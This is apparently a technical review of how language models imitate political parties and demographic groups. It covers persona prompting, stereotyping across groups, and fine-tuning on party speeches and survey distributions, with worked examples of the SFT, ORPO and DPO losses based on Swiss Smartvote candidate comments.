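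The same models described the American population as a whole fairly accurately, especially when they stated a percentage for each answer. They were much worse at predicting individuals' answers. No model beat a simple table of the most common answer for each demographic group, which was right 58.9% of the time. The exaggeration could also lead to poor decisions. Someone using the models to find which American group felt most strongly about an issue would have picked the wrong group about half the time.

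Models do not always exaggerate political differences, however. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models played 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and judged 131 moral scenarios. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in their answers. Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered around the neutral rating. A political label that strongly affects answers in a short prompt may have little effect in a long one, or moral scenarios may evoke less partisanship. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these scenarios, so 0.5% could be too low or about right compared with people.

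### Changing one trait changes others

The combinations of views and traits that models add to a persona aren't always ones that real people have. Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, studied this with personality traits, where large human datasets show which traits go together. They told GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone high or low in one of six traits, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness, and then gave them a 100-item personality questionnaire.

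For a prompt that targets trait k, the researchers measured the side effect on another trait j as a ratio:

side effect = change in trait j / change in trait k

If a prompt raises agreeableness by 2 units and honesty by 1, the side effect on honesty is 0.5, the change in honesty divided by the change in agreeableness. The researchers compared each ratio with the corresponding relationship among 25,914 people, measuring all traits in human standard deviations. The comparison shows whether the model's traits move together as people's do, although people's traits may be related without one causing the other.

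The models almost always followed the instruction about the named trait, but the side effects were often wrong. GPT-4o-mini's side effects differed from the human pattern by an average of 0.34 when the prompt asked for a low level of a trait and 0.69 when it asked for a high level. Llama's error rose from 0.51 to 0.87, and DeepSeek's only from 0.30 to 0.37. With the high-level prompts, the overall direction of the side effects was unrelated to the human pattern in Llama and partly opposed to it in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek.

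This work used older or smaller models and measured personality rather than political views, but the method would suit political research well. A researcher could change a persona's view on taxes, measure how far its views on immigration and abortion move, and compare the result with a survey. A model whose shifts matched the survey would have learned which views go together, as well as how to follow an instruction.

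### Which groups lose accuracy

Stereotyping harms some groups more than others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate texts were on a five-point scale. Each model rated the texts once without a persona and once for each demographic profile, such as "Black" or "woman". The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five ratings with the ratings from real members of the group.

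The ratings of one Reddit comment show why it was useful to compare whole distributions. All four men chose the second or third rating. Of the four women, two found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle rating and one chose the highest. Both groups have the same average, so a test based on averages would find no difference between them.

Without a persona, every instruction-tuned model matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated annotators better than less educated ones. Adding a profile barely changed how well these models matched annotators on average, because slight gains for white annotators and men were cancelled out by losses for Black and Asian annotators, women and people with graduate degrees.

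The losses were largest for offensiveness. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a five-point rating scale, that is like moving about 30% of the probability one step further from those annotators' ratings. Similarity fell by 0.035 for women and 0.087 for Black women.

The profiles often pushed ratings too far or in the wrong direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the matching profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, yet the matching profile added 0.039. For politeness, Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average, but the matching profile raised the models' ratings.

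With base models, by contrast, profiles improved the match with every group. The researchers compared 11 base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so instruction tuning is a likely source of the unequal effect. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but profiles helped them no more than smaller ones. Each text had only about six ratings, so the distributions of human ratings are rough for small groups, but a second measure based on the most common rating supported the main results.

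In political work, a persona prompt therefore needs testing on each group separately. A method that improves accuracy for a large party but reduces it for a small one could look harmless, or even beneficial, on average.

### Restoring variety

Adding detail to a persona doesn't reliably help avoid stereotypes. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions, using personas that described the same 20 people at four levels of detail. The shortest personas gave only an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." The longest added demographic facts and a life story of about 150 words. Yao extracted the separate opinions from each answer and measured how far apart their embeddings were.

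On most models, giving a persona only an occupation produced most of the increase in diversity. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location gave no consistent benefit, and on three of the seven models it made the opinions less diverse. Adding a life story restored some variety. Using more personas increased diversity more than describing each one at greater length. When Yao divided the 20 personas into four groups, 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. Chance accounts for some of this, since two random halves of the answers given without personas differed by about 30%.

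Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, and instructing the model to consider diverse perspectives both had negligible effects on diversity. These results concern the range of opinions, not how common each one is. Twenty personas could produce every view found in a party but give a fringe view as much space as the majority's.

Random variation also makes individual personas unreliable. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, diversity instructions and backstories. These changes brought correlations closer to human levels, mainly by making each persona less predictable. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Qwen's personas switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases when asked twice, so a simulated survey would have shown opinions changing even though nothing had happened to change them.

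Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting differences from its party. Their prompts stated how closely the person followed politics, what they valued, and where they departed from the party line. A Democrat might be "somewhat more conservative" than like-minded people on climate but more liberal on banking. Personas who paid less attention to politics departed from the party line more often. The researchers then made the answers less random and adjusted them to match each party's real percentages.

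With this method, Qwen's personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, and their views on unrelated issues were only 1.10 times as correlated as real people's. The method gets incongruous personas to hold their atypical views, at least on multiple-choice questions. It worked less well with GPT-6.1-Sol, which applied each departure too rigidly to every question on a topic. For this model, a plain instruction to hold mixed views produced more realistic correlations than this method did, after the results were adjusted to the party percentages.

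The added differences are random, so they make the simulated public more realistic without making any one persona match a real person. The researchers tested only American surveys, in which two parties dominate. A Swiss version would need to add differences from the positions of several parties. Rewording the prompt as an interview can also reduce some stereotyping, and developers can train a model on a group's whole distribution of beliefs.

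### When a typical view is enough

Many users want a group's typical or official position rather than a simulated public. Someone who asks where the SVP stands on closer ties with the EU wants the party's position, and an answer in the voice of an untypical member would mislead them. If a party has voted 60 to 40 to back a proposal, it is correct to say that the party supports it. Liu and colleagues themselves looked for the likely views of "a prototypical individual".

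This is a good defence of simplification, but it doesn't apply when a prompt specifies an untypical view, such as that of a liberal who favours higher military spending. It also doesn't justify exaggeration. Political views explain only about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, so the typical liberal and the typical conservative hardly differ on the subject. A model that gives them opposing views is misrepresenting even the typical view.

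To learn how divided a group is, a user can ask the model what percentage of the group holds each view instead of having one persona answer for everyone, but these estimates can overstate the division. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared such estimates with a large American political survey. The estimates made ideological groups look more divided than they were, especially liberals. The estimated averages were most accurate for moderates and got worse towards both ends of the political spectrum.

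## Fine-tuning on text labelled by group

Fine-tuning a model on a group's own speeches, posts or survey answers can change what the model associates with that group. Developers can train a separate model for each group, train one model that takes a group label as input, or represent each group with a short vector of learned numbers.

| Design | Data | What training changes | Cost | Adding a group |
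|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Texts by one group | A full model or an adapter for each group | Grows with every group | Train another model and leave the rest alone |
| Group label | Texts by all groups, each with a label | One model or adapter | One training run, in which large groups can dominate | Add labelled texts and train again |
| Learned vector | Many people's answers to the same questions | The vectors and a small network | Low, because the language model stays frozen | Fit a new vector to some of the group's answers |

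### A separate model for each community

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, one on Democrats' tweets and one on Republicans'. They inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed and left out anyone who followed politicians from both parties. They trained each copy on about 4.76 million tweets, passing through the data ten times, on graphics cards with only 12 GB of memory.

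The test used 30 people and groups that Americans had rated in a 2020 election survey. For Joe Biden, for example, both models completed "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the sentiment of the completions. The party whose model was more positive was predicted to like Biden more. These predictions matched the survey for 97.3% of the people and groups, averaged over five runs. The larger GPT-3 Curie, prompted with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican", scored 93.3% with the best of four wordings and 83.3% with the others.

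However, a simpler method, which measured the sentiment of real tweets containing the person's surname or the group's name, scored 93.3%, so the fine-tuned models got only about one more item in 30 right. The test also did not account for how far apart the parties were. About two-thirds of the generated tweets the researchers checked were copies of training tweets, so the models might do worse on issues their communities hadn't discussed.

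*Llama meets EU* (Chalkidis and Brandl, 2024) used the same design for the European Parliament, where national parties sit in cross-border groups. The researchers trained five adapters for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, each on one group's speeches from 2009 to 2023. They preceded each speech with the question "What is your opinion on" followed by the debate's title. They then gave the models 22 statements from a voting advice application for the 2019 European election.

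The models for the Greens and the far-right ID group closely matched the parties' real answers. The model for the centre-right EPP clearly didn't, although it had four times as many training speeches as the Greens' model (25,455 against 6,398). Chalkidis and Brandl suspect that the EPP's members disagree too much among themselves. Its positions may also be hard to infer. The researchers guessed German parties' official answers from the parties' own explanations, and were right 90% of the time for the Greens but only 75% for the CDU, an EPP member.

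The models also often chose one answer and then argued for the opposite, so the researchers coded the written explanations by hand. For the left-wing GUE/NGL group, the explanations matched the party's positions but the chosen answers did not, so a multiple-choice test alone would have suggested that the training had failed.

Separate models make it easy to give a small party enough training. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) trained an adapter for each party on material from its manifesto. It set the number of training steps at I = (N / B) × E, where N is the number of examples, B is how many the model processes at once and E is the number of passes through the data. With B = 2 and E = 5, each adapter goes through its own party's examples five times, which takes 2,500 steps for a party with 1,000 examples and 500 for one with 200.

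### One model for eleven British affiliations

Koniaris and colleagues trained on 447,778 speeches that 1,901 members of the British Parliament gave between 2015 and 2022. Each speech had labels for party, topic, political orientation, debate section and chamber (Commons or Lords). They dropped affiliations with fewer than 1,000 speeches, which left 11 of 28, including some that are not parties, such as the bishops in the House of Lords.

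The researchers trained adapters for five models on 80% of the speeches, with two passes through the data. They then had each model write speeches with and without its adapter. The prompts contained the same five fields, and 90% of them only asked the model to address a named debate. After removing failed outputs and incomplete ratings, they had 27,560 speeches, or 2,756 for each version of each model.

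The table shows the scores before and after fine-tuning. The alignment scores measure similarity to the average speech of a party or political orientation. For the other columns, a small language model rated the speeches from 1 to 10.

| Model | Party alignment | Spectrum alignment | Authenticity | Fit with party's positions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 → 0.576 | 0.397 → 0.488 | 4.36 → 6.13 | 6.18 → 7.28 | 4.80 → 5.42 |
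| Gemma 2 9B | 0.542 → 0.589 | 0.443 → 0.497 | 3.84 → 4.22 | 6.51 → 7.31 | 4.47 → 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.522 → 0.506 | 0.417 → 0.437 | 4.23 → 3.99 | 5.63 → 6.39 | 4.18 → 3.75 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.562 → 0.573 | 0.444 → 0.489 | 6.56 → 5.72 | 7.32 → 7.15 | 6.37 → 5.02 |
| Yi 6B | 0.424 → 0.581 | 0.344 → 0.492 | 2.97 → 6.13 | 5.39 → 7.33 | 3.10 → 5.41 |

Across all 14 measures and five models, 45 of 70 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement. Conciseness improved in every model, and coherence improved in every model except Gemma. Relevance to the prompt improved in three models and fell in two. In four of the five models, scores on an automatic measure of grammar and focus got worse, and speeches written from the same prompt became slightly more alike.

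Yi started with the lowest party alignment, gained the most, and finished second. Qwen, which started with the highest, barely improved on that measure and scored lower on all three ratings after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to have brought most of the models to a similar level. No human readers checked the ratings.

The sample speeches show that the models learned parliamentary conventions. Before training, Yi ended a Labour speech with "Speech generated by AI assistant." After training, the models thanked "my right hon. Friend" and replied to earlier speakers. They also made things up. Speaking as a Conservative, the fine-tuned Mistral said that 2018 marked 70 years since both the atomic bombing of Japan (1945) and the founding of NATO (1949).

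The amount of training data varied enormously between affiliations. The last column below is the average party alignment of the five fine-tuned models.

| Affiliation | Speeches | Speakers | Party alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 263,513 | 792 | 0.551 |
| Labour | 108,831 | 592 | 0.593 |
| Scottish National Party | 23,562 | 67 | 0.594 |
| Liberal Democrats | 23,517 | 168 | 0.568 |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 6,610 | 15 | 0.600 |
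| Green Party | 1,992 | 3 | 0.576 |
| Bishops | 1,150 | 41 | 0.602 |

Koniaris and colleagues conclude that party alignment depends mainly on how much data a party has and how coherent its ideology is. These averages don't support the claim about data, since the Conservatives have the most speeches and the lowest score in the table. But the scores are hard to compare across parties, because members of a small, uniform group speak more like their group's average.

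The imbalance could still do harm that this score doesn't detect. There are 132 Conservative speeches for every Green one, so training rewards accuracy on Conservative speeches far more. Showing the Green speeches more often would only partly help, because they come from just three people, and the model could learn those people's personal habits as if they were the party's.

The labels also reflect more than ideology. The Conservatives were in government throughout the period, so speeches with their label often come from ministers defending government policy. The Democratic Unionists, a Northern Irish party, are the only party with the orientation "Right". If a developer added a new right-wing party by supplying only that orientation, the speeches generated for it might sound like Northern Irish unionism.

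### Vectors learned from people's answers

Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, didn't use group labels to train their model. They grouped 18,339 Americans by their answers to 1,476 survey questions:

1. They converted each answer to a number r between 0 and 1, so that "worry a lot", "worry a little" and "not worry at all" became 0, 0.5 and 1.
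2. They gave every person i a vector uᵢ and every question j a vector qⱼ, each with 16 numbers. They adjusted these to minimise Σ (uᵢ · qⱼ − rᵢⱼ)², the total squared error over all the answers people had given. The product u · q multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so (0.8, 0.2) · (0.5, 1) = 0.6.
3. They sorted people with similar vectors into six clusters and used each cluster's average as its vector.
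4. They trained a small network to turn an individual's vector into a virtual token, a set of numbers that the language model processes like a word at the start of the prompt. The language model itself stayed frozen.

A user steers the model towards a group by feeding the group's average vector into the same network. The six clusters cut across demographic groups, although two leaned Republican and four leaned Democratic.

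With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, this method correctly predicted 61.8% of people's answers from their own vectors. Prompts listing 13 demographic traits reached 31.9%, and prompts with five of the person's other answers reached 39.3%, but the prompted model had no training on the survey, which makes the comparison favorable to the vectors. Replacing each person's vector with the average for their race still gave 53.3% accuracy, while the average for their party gave 55.6% and the average for their cluster 55.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how Americans in general answer these questions, and grouping people by their answers was hardly better than grouping them by party.

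A new person can be added with only a few answers, by fitting one new vector and keeping everything else fixed. Accuracy for new people was 41.4% with one answer, 55.1% with 20 and 58.8% with 100. The 75 answers in a long Smartvote questionnaire would probably be enough to place a candidate, even one who had written no comments. A divided party would need several vectors, because its average position could be one that none of its candidates hold.

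The test questions had also appeared in training with other people's answers, so the results don't show how well the vectors work on new questions. A later variant, *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), turns a user's vector into a whole adapter instead of a virtual token.

### Training on survey percentages

When a survey reports how a group's answers divide, a model can learn the percentages directly. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from American surveys, with about 70,000 pairs of a group and its distribution of answers. The prompt names a group g and asks a question q. The loss compares the real share of each answer a, written p_H, with the model's probability p_θ, and averages the result over all groups and questions:

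L(θ) = average of Σₐ p_H(a | q, g) × log [p_H(a | q, g) / p_θ(a | q, g)]

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which MAUVE also uses. If a party splits 60 to 40, a model that predicts 95 to 5 has a loss of 0.56, while one that predicts 50 to 50 has a loss of 0.02. The formula heavily penalises a model for leaving out the dissenters. Training only on the most common answer would instead push the model towards 100 to 0.

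The researchers trained on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center and tested on Pew questions about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. The scores are Wasserstein distances, so lower is better.

| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, fine-tuned | GSS, best prompt | GSS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
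| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

A baseline that gives every answer the same probability scored 0.178 on the Pew questions, and the prompted Llama 2 models did only slightly better. Even the smallest fine-tuned model did better than the prompted 70-billion-parameter one. All of these models were still far from 0.031, the distance between the full survey and a random resample of its respondents.

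A model could get better at predicting groups' answers by learning what Americans think on average while ignoring the group's name. To check for this, Suh and colleagues compared the model's predictions for one education level with the real answers of people at other levels. After fine-tuning, the predictions matched neighbouring levels better than distant ones, as real people's answers do, even though the training data included only two of the six levels. The model did not show this pattern before fine-tuning. For groups missing from the training data, fine-tuning closed 43% of the gap between prompting and the resampling limit, compared with 47% for groups that were included.

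The same study tested a system in which one model combined the outputs of separate community models. The system picked a group's most common answer more often than prompting did, but its distance from the real Pew percentages was 0.285, worse than a blind guess. The combining model may partly explain this, because chatbots tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer.

A quarter of the SubPOP data gave more than 70% of the improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models on individual answers from three surveys and found that even less data can be enough to restore variety. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the typical diversity of every model's answers was within 10% of the target. With fewer examples, one small model got worse. In *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), small models trained on biased samples, such as students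 only, still predicted votes better than GPT-4o did without fine-tuning. When trained on large random samples, the small models did no better than ordinary statistical classifiers.

These methods train a model only to choose answers. Multiple-choice answers can be a poor guide to what a model writes, so someone who needs a model to write a party's arguments would have to test its essays separately.

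### Group labels say little about individuals

A model can estimate a group's percentages accurately and still be poor at predicting its individual members. If 60% of a group says yes, a model that predicts yes for every member is wrong about 40% of them, even if its estimate of the percentage is exact.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn from training to predict individuals' ratings from their demographics. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both.

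For raters who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions. The ID number helped much more, and adding demographics to it made no real difference. For new raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

The researchers then split the known raters by how common their demographic profile was. Demographic information helped mainly when a rater's profile was unique, and brought no consistent gain for common profiles. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual raters, without learning how the group's ratings differed.

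Party membership might predict political answers better than age or gender predicts these ratings. But the same shortcut is a risk with small parties. A model could do well on the British Greens' speeches by recognising three familiar speakers, then fail on speeches by a fourth. Researchers should therefore test on politicians whose speeches weren't in the training data.

### Why imitation can leave parties sounding alike

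Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a party's texts trains the model to reproduce them word by word. For an answer y to question q under party label m, the loss is:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, m, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training counts every word equally, whether or not it expresses the party's position. Suppose two parties give 20-word answers that differ only in that the first says "more" where the second says "less". Before training, the model gives each shared word a probability of 0.8, and "more" and "less" 0.5 each. Training on the first party's answer raises the shared words to 0.9 and "more" to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for "less".

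The two parties' answers have 19 words in common, and these words account for 87% of the drop in loss. The first party's answer becomes 13 times as likely as before, but the rival's answer also becomes 5.6 times as likely because the model has learned to predict the shared words better. Under the first party's label, the model still produces "less" 30% of the time.

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports a similar effect in a small model trained only on the preferred replies from a chat dataset. The rejected replies also became more likely, sometimes more so than the preferred ones. The standard loss has no term that directly penalises a rejected reply.

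The loss is still lowest when the model matches the true distribution of a party's answers, so a model with enough data and training would eventually learn the deciding word. But real training runs stop earlier, and a small party may have few texts in which that word appears. Chalkidis and Brandl's results for the Greens and ID show that imitation can still separate parties when their positions are consistent.

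*Digital Pantheon* gives a related reason for not stopping at imitation. It argues that SFT changes only the model's style and leaves its tendency towards encyclopaedic neutrality in place, so the model returns to neutral answers under hostile questioning. In the Swiss study by Stammbach and colleagues, imitation reduced the word overlap between parties' answers by about 30% compared with ChatGPT, and training that also used rival parties' answers reduced it further.

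## Training on contrasting answers from rival parties

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on what a party's own candidates wrote, so it can also make a rival's answer more likely. Preference training adds an answer to avoid. Each example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In party training, the rejected answer can be a good reply from the wrong party, whereas in chatbot training it is usually a worse reply.

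### Two candidates answering one question

Stammbach and colleagues built their pairs from comments Swiss candidates wrote for Smartvote. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a Swiss policy advisor and a member of party p, specified the reply language l, and asked for an opinion on issue q. The chosen answer was a comment on q in language l by a candidate of party p, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same issue in the same language by a candidate of another party.

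Everything except the party stays fixed because the model will use any difference that helps it tell the two answers apart.

| What differs between the two comments | What the model could learn |
|---|---|
| Party and language | Prefer the comment in the requested language |
| Party and issue | Prefer the comment that is on topic |
| Party only | Prefer the comment that fits the party |

An SP candidate's comment is the chosen answer under the SP label and may also be the rejected answer under the SVP label. If the model ignored the label, the two updates would largely cancel out, so the model has to connect the party's name to the content. The writer's age, canton and style still vary from pair to pair, but those differences average out unless they correlate with party.

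The comments came from the national elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. The training set had 92,986 comments on 203 issues. The development and test sets covered seven issues each, with 4,262 and 5,488 comments. All 14 issues were new in 2023, so the model had to infer each party's position on questions that weren't in its training data. About 76% of the training comments were in German, 22% in French and 2% in Italian, so there were only about ten Italian comments per issue for making pairs.

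### The ORPO loss

The researchers trained an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation and contrast in a single loss. Hong and colleagues define it in four steps, where x is the whole prompt:

1. Average the log-probabilities of the answer's n tokens: log P(y | x) = (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).
2. Convert the result into odds: odds(y) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x)).
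3. Divide the chosen answer's odds by the rejected answer's odds to get the odds ratio, OR.
4. Turn the ratio into a penalty and add it to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_SFT + λ · L_OR, with L_OR = −log σ(log OR) = log(1 + 1/OR)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The averaging in the first step keeps a long comment from scoring badly just because it has more words. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes this averaging as a form of length regularisation.

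The next table works through the loss for a model that separates the two answers poorly and one that separates them well.

| Quantity | Chosen 0.3, rejected 0.2 | Chosen 0.5, rejected 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of the two answers | 0.43 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.11 |
| Odds ratio | 1.71 | 9 |
| Penalty L_OR | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning loss L_SFT | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Total with λ = 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.70 |

The penalty is a small part of the total loss, but it strengthens training on the words that distinguish the two answers, where imitation has little effect. Suppose that, after some fine-tuning, the model gives each shared word in the two 20-word answers a probability of 0.9, "more" 0.7 and "less" 0.3. Raising "more" to 0.9 and lowering "less" to 0.1 reduces the fine-tuning loss by only 0.013, because that loss averages over all 20 words. The same change reduces the penalty from 0.54 to 0.38. Even with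 λ at 0.1, this lowers the total loss by a further 0.016, which more than doubles the reduction from getting the deciding word right.

The penalty's updates also get smaller as training succeeds, because their size depends on 1 / (1 + OR). This factor falls from 0.37 in the first column to 0.10 in the second.

Hong and colleagues chose odds over a plain ratio of probabilities to avoid suppressing the rejected answer too strongly. With a plain ratio, the second column's penalty would be 0.18. To bring it down to 0.11, the model would have to cut the rejected answer's probability from 0.1 to about 0.06. Suppressing the rejected answer this strongly is a problem when imitation and contrast happen together, because the rejected comment contains many words the model still needs to write about the issue. In their experiments on general chat data, they set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for the larger models.

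### How DPO differs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the better-known alternative, DPO. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy, normally the same model after supervised fine-tuning. The derivation starts from a reward r(x, y), a number for how good an answer is:

1. The probability that people prefer the chosen answer y_w to the rejected answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model.
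2. Training should raise the average reward without moving the model π far from the reference π_ref. It therefore maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two.
3. The best solution is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other.

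Putting the result into the first step gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Suppose the two answers are single tokens with reference probabilities of 0.3 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one. Before training, the model equals its reference, so the DPO loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.63. It also falls, to 0.65, if the probabilities drop to 0.2 and 0.05, because DPO rewards a wider gap even when the party's own answer becomes less likely. With ORPO and λ = 0.1, the total loss would rise in that case, because the fine-tuning term penalizes the drop in the chosen answer's probability.

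DPO also needs more computation than ORPO. For each pair, the trained model and the frozen copy each process both answers, so DPO needs four passes instead of two.

Stammbach and colleagues also tried DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but found the early output unsatisfactory. They didn't tune the settings of any method and thought other algorithms could probably match ORPO. Hong and colleagues had a similar failure when a Llama 2 model trained with DPO wrote text they couldn't evaluate. Other researchers have successfully trained partisan models with DPO. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), for example, used contrasting statements from English-language manifestos. Stammbach and colleagues' poor results with DPO are therefore more likely to come from their training recipe than from DPO itself.

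### What the Swiss model gained

The ORPO model's answers for different parties had an average word overlap of 0.24, about half the figure for GPT-3.5 given only a party label. Its answers were also the most similar to the candidates' own comments as measured by MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts.

| Model | MAUVE, all 14 unseen issues |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, prompt only | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.16 |
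| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, supervised fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, example comments in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

Much of the improvement is available without any training, since GPT-3.5 with a few example comments did better than the fine-tuned Llama 3. Some of the gap between fine-tuning and ORPO may come from their settings rather than the rival answers, because the researchers took those settings from different earlier recipes.

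Neither score measures whether an answer fits its party, so the human judgments are the most important result. An annotator with a political science degree read 200 pairs of answers from four models, along with real comments from the party's candidates, and picked the answer closer to those comments and to the party's known position. The annotator preferred the ORPO model's answer in about 60% of its comparisons, and more often when the annotator felt sure of the party's position.

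To check the annotator's judgments, the research team and the mayor of a Swiss city discussed what a good answer would contain and then judged 40 pairs. Their agreement with the annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.55, or 0.84 with ties excluded.

That is still a small evaluation. If the researchers drew the pairs evenly from the four models, only about 100 of the 200 involved the ORPO model, and a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Their analysis of the reasons also suggests a narrower lead. Of 68 comparisons with a clear winner, accuracy decided 35, and the ORPO model won 60% of those. Nuance decided 27, of which the ORPO model won only 44%. If it won half of the remaining six, it won about 36 of the 68, or 53%. The training seems to have made the answers more accurate but less nuanced.

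The annotator was also instructed to consider the party's mainstream position. An answer in a dissenter's voice would probably have lost, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the model can reproduce disagreement within a party.

A later test of ORPO was much less favourable. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) used the Swiss study's settings to train a separate model for each of 18 Smartvote candidates. Each model learned from 48 of its candidate's answers and then predicted 12 others. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". Random guessing gets 50.

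| Base model | ORPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.9 | 61.1 |
| Magistral 24B | 23.3 | 67.6 |

This result shows that the settings that worked for Swiss party comments can fail badly on a closely related task, and that ORPO isn't a safe default for predicting positions. It isn't a replication, because the models learned one person's yes-or-no answers from very little data, with no party label to separate rivals.

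The training comments date from 2015 to 2023, but the prompt doesn't include a date, so if a party changed its position during that time, both positions appear under the same label. Adding the election year to the prompt might help, as dated web addresses did for CTRL, but the model would still lack any positions adopted after 2023.

More detailed labels are also an unsolved problem. Smartvote records 33 attributes for each candidate, including canton, age, profession and favourite films, but preliminary runs that added more of them to the prompt failed. Those runs used Mistral models and DPO, so the method may be at fault rather than the labels. An informal trial replaced the party label with "for" or "against" the proposal, and the trained models gave more varied answers than untrained ones.

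### From party answers to an overview

Stammbach and colleagues also proposed using the trained model to inform voters, with a short loop:

1. Start with an empty list of answers.
2. For each party, put its name in the prompt, have the trained model answer the question, and add the answer to the list.
3. Give the full list to GPT-4o and ask for a summary.

The larger model writes better than the small one but has a strong default stance, so in this loop it only combines positions that the small model supplies. Because each party gets its own prompt, no party's answer can influence another's.

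Balance in this loop means one answer per party, so a party with 3% of the vote gets as much space as one with 28%. A divided party also gets only one answer. Sampling several answers per party would show some of the disagreements within it, unless training has removed them.

GPT-4o can also omit or add information. The published overview of the schooling question attributes positions to "some parties" and "others", so a reader can't tell who holds which view. It also includes a call to focus on integration, which appears in none of the four party answers the researchers printed. Requiring GPT-4o to name the party behind each claim would make such additions easier to check.

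### What a rival's answer teaches

Comments from rival parties are convenient as rejected answers because nobody has to write or rate them. But when two parties agree, the model learns to avoid a comment that its own party would endorse.

Suppose a fraction a of the party's candidates and a fraction b of its rivals support a proposal. A random pair favours support over opposition with probability a(1 − b), and opposition over support with probability (1 − a)b. The difference is a − b, so the pairs train the model on how the party differs from its rivals rather than on what the party thinks. If 60% of the party's candidates and 80% of its rivals support the proposal, the pairs push the model towards opposition, even though most of the party's candidates support it.

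The amount of damage depends on the loss. The next table shows the share of "yes" answers that minimizes each loss, assuming that 60% of the party's candidates support the proposal and that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers. For DPO, the reference model starts with the correct 60%.

| Rivals who support the proposal | DPO, β = 0.1 | ORPO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 62% |
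| 50% | 99% | 59% |
| 80% | Under 0.1% | 57% |

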